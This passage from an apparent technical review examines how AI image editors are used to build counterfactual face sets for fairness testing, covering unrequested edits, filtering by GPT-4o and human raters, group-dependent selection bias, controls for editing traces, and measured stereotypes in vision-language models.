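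In the hair sessions, 25 of the 40 instructions concerned hair colour, and the rest hairstyle, hair type, beards or moustaches. The editors made these numbers of unrequested changes per 100 instructions:

| Editor | CelebA | CelebSET |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, or Nano Banana (2025) | 15.0 | 17.0 |
| SeedEdit 3.0 (2025) | Not tested | 18.8 |
| Bagel-Edit (2025) | 18.5 | 24.1 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext Pro (2025) | 19.5 | 23.5 |
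| Qwen-Edit (2025) | 24.9 | 32.1 |
| FLUX.1-dev (2024) | 66.4 | 72.2 |

FLUX.1-dev did far worse because its developers designed it mainly to generate pictures, not edit them.

The most common unrequested changes follow familiar correlations. Asking for a bob cut often made the hair straight or brown, and asking for straight hair often made it brown. None of the most common unrequested changes came from a request to change hair colour. Hair colour may therefore be fairly safe to edit, although Nair and colleagues do not report a separate rate for it. Their colours include brown, black, white, red and green, but not blond.

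The editors made more unrequested changes to images of men than to images of women. In CelebA's hair sessions, the rates for Nano Banana were 18.0 for men and 12.6 for women, and the rates for Qwen-Edit were 30.4 for men and 20.4 for women. In CelebSET, dark-skinned men, a group of only 16 people, had the highest rates with every editor, reaching 32.1 with Nano Banana and 49.9 with Qwen-Edit. Older faces usually had more unrequested changes than younger ones.

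Two of the eight recorded features are beards and moustaches, which editors have more opportunity to alter on men, so part of the gender gap may come from the choice of features. The gap would still matter in a fairness test. If a hair edit also changes men's beards, a classifier's output may change more often for men even if hair colour itself has the same effect on the output for everyone.

Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people on 79.65% of 2,400 judgements, and its errors make the measured rate less certain. If these errors had been random, comparing the seven features that an instruction should leave alone would have produced about two false changes per edit, many times the measured rate. Most errors must therefore repeat from one picture to the next, as when the model labels slightly wavy hair "straight" both times. But even a small share of errors that do not repeat could account for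 much of the measured rate.

The count also leaves out makeup, skin tone, facial expression and apparent age. Nair and colleagues excluded makeup because the overall tint of a picture can hide it. An editor could therefore add lipstick to every blond woman without lowering its score.

Smaller tests show other faults:

- *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026) found unintended skin changes when FLUX Kontext made a series of edits.
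- In *SafeFix* (2025), one attempt to give a CelebA face red hair reddened the background and left the hair as it was.
- *Seeing the Edit* (2026) reports that Qwen-Image-Edit sometimes generated a new scene instead of editing the old one.

A tester can easily catch that last fault, because comparing the two pictures shows changes almost everywhere. *FlowID* (2026) describes a newer method that preserved identity better than FLUX Kontext on FFHQ faces and followed instructions about equally well. Its results pool edits to hair colour with edits to beards, glasses and expressions.

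### Editors from late 2026, with and without a mask

Ilyosbekov (2026), in *Localize, Don't Beautify*, tested newer commercial editors on previews of cosmetic surgery. The instructions asked for a different nose or a firmer jaw and neck, and told the editor to leave skin texture, wrinkles and lighting alone. The measure compares the average colour change in the requested area, $\Delta_{\text{target}}$, with the change in a part of the upper face that should have stayed the same, $\Delta_{\text{other}}$:

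$$\text{localisation} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{target}} + \Delta_{\text{other}}}$$

A score of 1 means that nothing changed in the protected area, and 0.5 means that both areas changed equally. These are the median scores from November 2026:

| Editor | Nose | Jaw and neck |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| GPT Image 2.6 Flare | 0.734 | 0.606 |
| GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst | 0.734 | 0.617 |
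| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 0.733 | 0.604 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 0.673 | 0.537 |

FLUX 3's perfect score for the jaw is misleading, because the editor mostly returned the photograph unchanged. For the nose, it made a clear edit and left the protected area almost untouched. The other editors changed the upper face considerably despite explicit instructions. In the example pictures, GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst smoothed the forehead and the skin around the eyes, which could easily affect a classifier for age or attractiveness.

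Ilyosbekov then pasted only the requested area of each edited picture back into the original photograph, as MaskFaceGAN does with hair and skin. The median score across all editors rose from 0.682 to 0.989, while the colour change in the requested area fell only from 6.6 to 6.1. Pasting leaves the protected area unchanged by design, so the useful finding is that it keeps most of the edit and works without access to the editor's internals. The edit costs about five cents per picture, and pasting adds nothing to that.

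The test used only 15 artificial faces, based on eight generated people, and included no hair edits. Commercial editors often shift or rescale the head, so the program has to align the two pictures before pasting. When an edit narrowed the jaw, the old outline sometimes remained faintly visible. This should be less of a problem when changing hair colour, because the outline stays in place, but loose strands are harder to mask than a nose.

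## Fairness test sets made with diffusion models

Text-driven editors get some pictures wrong, so anyone building a fairness test set with them has to decide what to do with the failures. In *Synthetic Counterfactual Faces* (2024), Ramesh, Rosenberg and colleagues edited generated faces and used software to reject the bad results. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (first presented in 2024), Jung, Yu and colleagues edited real photographs and had people pick out the usable results. Chen, Huang and colleagues, in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, kept every picture and measured how much the remaining faults mattered.

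| | Ramesh and colleagues | Jung and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pictures | 4,800 generated faces | 1,352 real photographs | 48 real photographs |
| What the edits change | 19 attributes | Sex | Race and gender |
| Edited pictures | 91,200 | 1,352 | 480 |
| Kept | 15,542 (17%) | 374 (28%) | All |

A filter removes only the faults it is designed to detect. If edits fail more often for some groups, filtering also leaves groups that no longer match.

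### An automatic filter for generated faces

Ramesh and colleagues covered eight groups, one for each combination of four ethnicities (East Asian, Indian, White and Black) and two sexes. For each group, they gave 100 celebrity names to a version of Stable Diffusion tuned for realistic photographs. They made six pictures per name and checked by hand that all six showed the same person. They then added attributes such as glasses, a thick beard or red hair with SEGA, a method that steers the image generator towards a feature described in words. They used the same edit strength for every face, so a strength that suited one face could be too weak or too strong for another.

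The filter's first stage screens for distorted faces. Ramesh and colleagues trained it on ordinary generated faces and on faces they deliberately edited too strongly. They also had 150 people label 1,368 edited faces, 131 of which were distorted. They used these labels to set a separate cut-off for each combination of attribute and group, meant to catch at least 97% of the distorted faces. But with 152 combinations, each cut-off is based on fewer than one distorted face on average. Some groups may therefore have lost more pictures than others by chance.

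The next stage checked the attributes. OpenAI's GPT-4o received the original and edited faces side by side and output yes or no for each of 17 attributes, while another program estimated age. The team kept a pair if the edit had added the intended attribute, no unrelated attribute on the list had changed, and the estimated age had changed by less than ten years. For the attributes "old" and "young", the estimated age had to change by at least ten years in the right direction. The team also allowed changes that naturally go together, such as a face mask hiding a moustache.

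This filter can catch a beard edit that also curls the hair, or a lipstick edit that also makes the person look fifteen years older. It cannot catch changes to skin tone, face shape, earrings or background, because none of these is on the list. The only hair colours it covers are red and blue, so an edit that turned black hair brown would pass. It also does not check identity, apparent sex or ethnicity.

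GPT-4o also makes mistakes. When Nair and colleagues compared its answers with people's on features such as hair, beards and glasses, it agreed with them only 70% of the time. Such errors let bad pairs through and reject good ones. If GPT-4o wrongly reported a change in 5% of cases, independently for each of the 17 attributes, it would reject 58% of perfect edits.

Ramesh and colleagues had people check 751 of the surviving pairs, and 564 (75%) passed. The standard was lenient, since only one annotator had to approve the attributes, and 43 pairs that failed the first round of ratings passed in a second. Some of the remaining failures may still be oversights by the annotators. Only 19 pairs failed because people thought the edited face belonged to someone else, so the missing identity check seems to have done little harm.

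### Testing Instagram's image model

Ramesh and colleagues used the pictures to test a model inside Instagram's Android app, which other researchers had found by reverse engineering. The model scores how well a picture matches hundreds of concepts, such as "face" or "beard". The same edit changed these scores by different amounts in different groups:

| Edit | Concept | Smallest average change | Largest average change |
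|---|---|---|---|
| Face mask | Face | −0.09, Black men | −0.22, East Asian men and Indian women |
| Glasses | Eyeglasses | +0.24, East Asian men | +0.38, Black women |
| Sunglasses | Sunglass | +0.39, Black women | +0.68, East Asian men |
| Thick beard | Beard | +0.13, Indian men | +0.69, East Asian women |

Ramesh and colleagues read these differences as disparities in the model, but the edits could also have caused them. SEGA may have drawn larger or darker sunglasses on East Asian men, and the filter doesn't hold the size of the change constant, whereas Wu and colleagues did when they compared GAN edits. The starting faces may differ too. The filter removes men who already have a thick beard, but it may leave in men with stubble, for whom adding a beard is a smaller change.

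The largest beard figure, for thick beards on East Asian women, is also the least reliable. Ramesh and colleagues state that they left out every combination in which people approved fewer than half of the sampled edits, but they included this one, where people approved none of the five. For shoulder-length hair, the filter left only two pictures of Indian women and three of White women, probably because most of the women already had long hair. The estimate for Indian women is 0.12 with a margin of error of 88, so it is uninformative.

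### Photographs that people selected

Jung and colleagues edited test photographs from CelebA and from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), an older collection of pictures of public figures. They used InstructPix2Pix with the instruction "turn the woman into a man" or the reverse. The classifiers they were testing predict blond hair on CelebA and smiling on LFW, so the edits had to leave hair color and expression unchanged, respectively.

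Five annotators judged each pair using a list of features that tend to differ between the sexes, such as facial hair, jawline and brow ridge. Jung and colleagues kept a pair if at least three of the five called it correct. That left 230 of 720 pairs from CelebA (32%) and 144 of 632 from LFW (23%).

People can reject a pair for a fault nobody had listed in advance, such as a strange ear or a different expression, but they miss faint changes. InstructPix2Pix also tends to remove makeup when it makes a woman's face more masculine, and Jung and colleagues did not want to lose pairs for that reason alone, so they told the people checking the pairs to accept changes in makeup. A classifier that reacts only to makeup will therefore seem to react to sex. Denton and colleagues had found that a makeup edit could change a smile classifier's output.

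Five other people then rated the pairs that remained:

| | Sex changed as intended | Blond hair, grey hair and smile unchanged (average) |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA pairs | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| LFW pairs | 98.6% | 93.8% |

These ratings are high, but the right-hand column averages three features, which could hide a higher failure rate for one of them. If all the failures in LFW concerned the smile, the smile would have changed in 18.8% of the pairs, and an ordinary smile classifier changed its answer on 18.1%. For blond hair in CelebA, the corresponding figures are 12.1% and 10.3%. In the worst case, then, the classifiers could have been responding correctly to real changes in the feature they were built to detect. The features probably changed in fewer pairs than this, since some of the failures must concern the other features, and publishing the three ratings separately would show how many. The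 raters also saw the original labels on screen, which may have made them less likely to notice a change.

### Fair to each face but not to each group

Jung and colleagues used the pairs to test whether a classifier that gives the same answer for both versions of a face also treats women and men equally as groups. They measured group fairness on real, unedited photographs. They compared women and men with the same true label, such as blond hair, and took the largest difference in how often the classifier gave a particular answer.

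| Training method | CelebA: answers changed by the edit | CelebA: gap between the sexes | LFW: answers changed by the edit | LFW: gap between the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 47.1 points | 18.1% | 7.7 points |
| Penalty for different outputs within a pair | 2.5% | 51.0 points | 9.2% | 8.7 points |
| Matching an ordinary classifier's average output | 4.4% | 13.2 points | 7.9% | 1.9 points |

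The penalty, which works like the one Dash and colleagues used to repair their attractiveness classifier, made the classifiers much more consistent on edited pairs but did not shrink the gap between the sexes. Jung and colleagues say the gap got worse, although the increases are within the variation between training runs.

They explain the result with hair length, which goes along with sex in the photographs but which the edit is not supposed to change. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of blond people with long hair and 40% of those with short hair, whatever their sex. Turning a woman into a man with the same hair never changes its answer, so it passes the counterfactual test perfectly. Now suppose that 90% of women and 10% of men have long hair. The classifier recognises

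$$0.9 \times 90\% + 0.1 \times 40\% = 85\%$$

of blond women, but only

$$0.1 \times 90\% + 0.9 \times 40\% = 45\%$$

of blond men. Jung and colleagues prove that, under their causal model of how the pictures arise, the gap for such a classifier cannot exceed the largest effect that hair length alone has on its answers. Here that limit is 50 points and the gap is 40.

They then tested the explanation on 160 photographs. They painted rough strokes where hair should be added or removed, and a diffusion model turned the strokes into hair or background. This changed the ordinary classifier's answer in 15.3% of cases, compared with 20.4% for the classifier trained with the penalty. The difference suggests that a classifier trained to ignore one easy clue relies more on another.

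The remedy uses the ordinary classifier as a teacher, because it depends less on hair length. The new classifier learns to give both versions of a face the same output, the average of the teacher's two outputs. Hair edits then changed the new classifier's answer in only 10.9% of cases. Accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.5% to 93.1%.

InstructPix2Pix also made the training pairs, and nobody filtered them. As with the repair by Dash and colleagues, the retrained classifiers may just have learned to ignore the traces that the editor leaves. This cannot explain the smaller gap between the sexes, because that gap was measured on unedited photographs.

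Whether an edit to a person's sex should also change hair length depends on what the tester means by sex. Kohler-Hausmann raised this objection about race. A tester who counted hair length as part of looking like a woman would change it too, and the counterfactual test would then reveal the problem.

### Ten versions of every photograph

Chen and colleagues call their pictures FOCUS and the accompanying questions REFLECT. They used Nano Banana Pro (Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image) to make the ten versions of each photograph, which differ in race and gender. They instructed the model to keep the expression, approximate age, clothes, pose and background, but let it adjust the hairstyle where necessary to suit the new face.

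No pictures were rejected, so every photograph has all ten versions and the groups stay balanced. Faulty pictures also stay in the set, so the conclusions depend on the checks. The comparison of pixels inside and outside the face would reveal changes to clothes or background. GPT-4o's labels for a sample of the pictures matched the intended race in 97.9% of cases and the intended gender in all of them. Another check covered changes in expression, but none covered apparent age, attractiveness, makeup or hairstyle. If the editor made some groups look five years older, a model might assign them a higher income for that reason.

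In the main test, Chen and colleagues showed a vision-language model two versions of one photograph and had it choose which person seemed to have the higher income, seemed better educated, or would be more comfortable to ask for directions. They tested all 45 possible pairs for each photograph, or 2,160 pairs per question. They showed each pair in both orders and counted it only if the model chose the same person both times.

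For any two groups, such as Black women and White men, one wins more often than the other. This is how often the more successful group won, averaged over all pairs of groups:

| Model | Income | Education | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 92% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 89% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 | 89% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL | 88% | 75% | 79% |

A model with no preference would score around 56%, because one group always comes out slightly ahead by chance. The models tended to choose men over women on income and women over men on safety. Black women also lost to almost every other group on income.

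These percentages measure how consistent a preference is, not how large. A model that associates one face with $500 more a year than another will choose it every time, just as it would if the difference were $50,000. Chen and colleagues asked the models to approximate how people might judge others by appearance, even if those judgements reflect stereotypes, so the answers are good evidence that the models have learned the stereotypes but weaker evidence of how the models would treat people when making a decision.

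The test set becomes less balanced once the models answer. Chen and colleagues had to discard 13% of the comparisons on income, 9% on education and 35% on safety, mostly because the model refused to choose. The share of safety comparisons they could keep differed between racial groups by about 11 percentage points.

They also repeated part of the work on 12 of the photographs with a second editor, OpenAI's GPT-5 Image. This time the models saw one picture at a time and estimated salary or education. For each of six occupations, the researchers checked whether the difference between men and women pointed in the same direction with both editors. Testing three models on two questions gave six comparisons. The directions matched for all six occupations in two comparisons, for four in one, and for only three in each of the rest, which is no better than a coin toss. Each direction rests on 20 pictures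 per editor, so chance may explain many of the disagreements. But the check does not show that the direction of a gender gap is independent of the editor, and it did not cover the forced choices.

### When edits fail more often for some groups

Jung and colleagues rejected 70% of the LFW edits that started from a photograph of a woman and 69% of those that started from a man. In CelebA, however, they rejected 57% of the edits for women and 80% for men. They had started with equal numbers of each, so about 155 photographs of women and 72 of men remain. The original selection also had equal numbers of blond and non-blond people of both sexes, but in the final set most blond people are women and most men are not blond.

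Similarly, in Ramesh and colleagues' survey of generated faces, people approved 49 of 60 pairs in which the edit gave a man a moustache, goatee or thick beard, but only 29 of 60 in which it gave a woman one. They approved none of the 15 pairs meant to make Black men, Black women or Indian men look younger, compared with 16 of 25 for the other groups.

If the only problem were that one group had become smaller, a tester could report each group separately or give its pictures more weight. It is harder to correct for which faces survive within a group. In this invented example, half of the women and half of the men have faces that are hard to edit. The classifier changes its answer on 5% of the easy faces and 25% of the hard ones, regardless of sex:

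| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Easy faces that pass the filter | 60% | 20% |
| Hard faces that pass the filter | 20% | 20% |
| Answers changed, all faces | 15% | 15% |
| Answers changed, faces that pass | 10% | 15% |

The classifier treats women and men identically, but the filtered set makes it look less stable on men. In general, let $K$ be 1 if a pair passes the filter and 0 if not, and let $F$ be 1 if the classifier's answer changes and 0 if not. Within a group, the filter shifts the measured rate by

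$$P(F = 1 \mid K = 1) - P(F = 1) = \frac{\text{Cov}(K, F)}{P(K = 1)}$$

The shift is zero if passing the filter is uncorrelated with how the classifier reacts. Otherwise, the same covariance causes a larger shift in a group where fewer pairs pass. With Jung and colleagues' rejection rates for CelebA, it would shift the result for men about twice as much as the result for women.

Which group a filter removes most depends on what it checks. In tests by Nair and colleagues, Qwen-Edit made more unrequested changes to men's faces, so a filter for such changes would remove more images of men. But on the CelebSET photographs, Qwen-Edit preserved women's identity less well, so a filter for identity would remove more images of women. Over four successive hair edits, a face-recognition score for light-skinned women averaged 52% below its starting value, the largest drop of any group. The editing models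 tested by Seo and colleagues lightened the skin of Indian and Black people most often, so a filter for skin tone would mostly remove images of them.

Testers can reduce these losses by rerunning the editor with different random noise until an edit passes. If one attempt in five succeeds and the attempts are independent, ten attempts would produce a usable edit for 89% of faces. The rest, and any faces on which the editor always fails, would still be missing. Testers can also discard all versions of a photograph when one fails, which keeps the groups matched but loses many photographs. If each of ten versions has a 90% chance of passing, only 35% of photographs would remain, and those would be the easiest to edit.

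### Does the classifier react to the editing itself?

An edit also leaves traces unrelated to the attribute, such as smoother skin or slightly different colours. The tester can have the same editor redraw the face without changing the attribute, as Dash and colleagues did with their GAN. If the classifier scores the original and the redrawn picture differently, it is reacting to those traces. Comparing the blond version with the redrawn picture, rather than with the original, gives a closer estimate of the effect of hair colour.

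*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a similar control, using everyday scenes instead of faces. The researchers had Qwen-Image-Edit remove one object from each of 500 pictures and, separately, reproduce the same pictures unchanged. A vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then judged whether a sentence fitted each picture.

| How the model answered | Answers changed, nothing removed | Answers changed, object removed |
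|---|---|---|
| Answer first, explanation afterwards | 3.6% | 9.4% |
| Reasoning first, then the answer | 8.0% | 13.8% |

Removing an object changed more answers than redrawing the picture alone, so the removal itself had an effect. But redrawing alone changed more than a third as many answers as removal did when the model answered before reasoning, and more than half as many when it reasoned first. A tester who compared only the original and edited pictures would have attributed all the changes to the missing object.

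The size of this problem varies. *PRISM* (2025), which edits medical images with Stable Diffusion, reports that reconstructing an image without editing it left a classifier's scores almost unchanged. Testers need to repeat this control for each combination of editor and classifier.

It can also underestimate the traces, because an editor instructed to preserve everything may redraw less than one changing the hair. Asking the editor to repaint dark hair in the same dark colour would be a fairer comparison. Turning the hair blond and then dark again would probably overestimate the traces, because the picture is edited twice. Running both versions would give the tester a range.

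None of the three face test sets includes such a control. Ramesh and colleagues compare a generated face with an edited version of it, so both pictures come from the same generator, but only one was edited with SEGA. Jung and colleagues are more exposed to the problem because they compare an edited picture with a real photograph.

The results limit how much of the drop in accuracy the editing can explain. The ordinary blond-hair classifier was right on 95.5% of CelebA's test photographs but only 77.2% of the edited pictures. Its answer changed between the original and the edited picture in only 10.3% of pairs, so its accuracy on the originals was at most 87.5%. At least eight points of the 18.3-point drop must therefore come from the choice of photographs, which includes a larger share of difficult cases than CelebA as a whole.

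Chen and colleagues avoid the most obvious imbalance, because both pictures in every comparison come from the editor. The traces of editing may still differ in strength. Editing a photograph of a White man to show a White man should require less redrawing than editing it to show an Asian woman, so the version closest to the original person may look the most natural. That version could also serve as the missing control. One of the ten versions of each photograph should show someone from the same group as the original person, so the researchers would only have to ask the models the same single-picture questions about the 48 original photographs and compare the answers with those for the matching versions.
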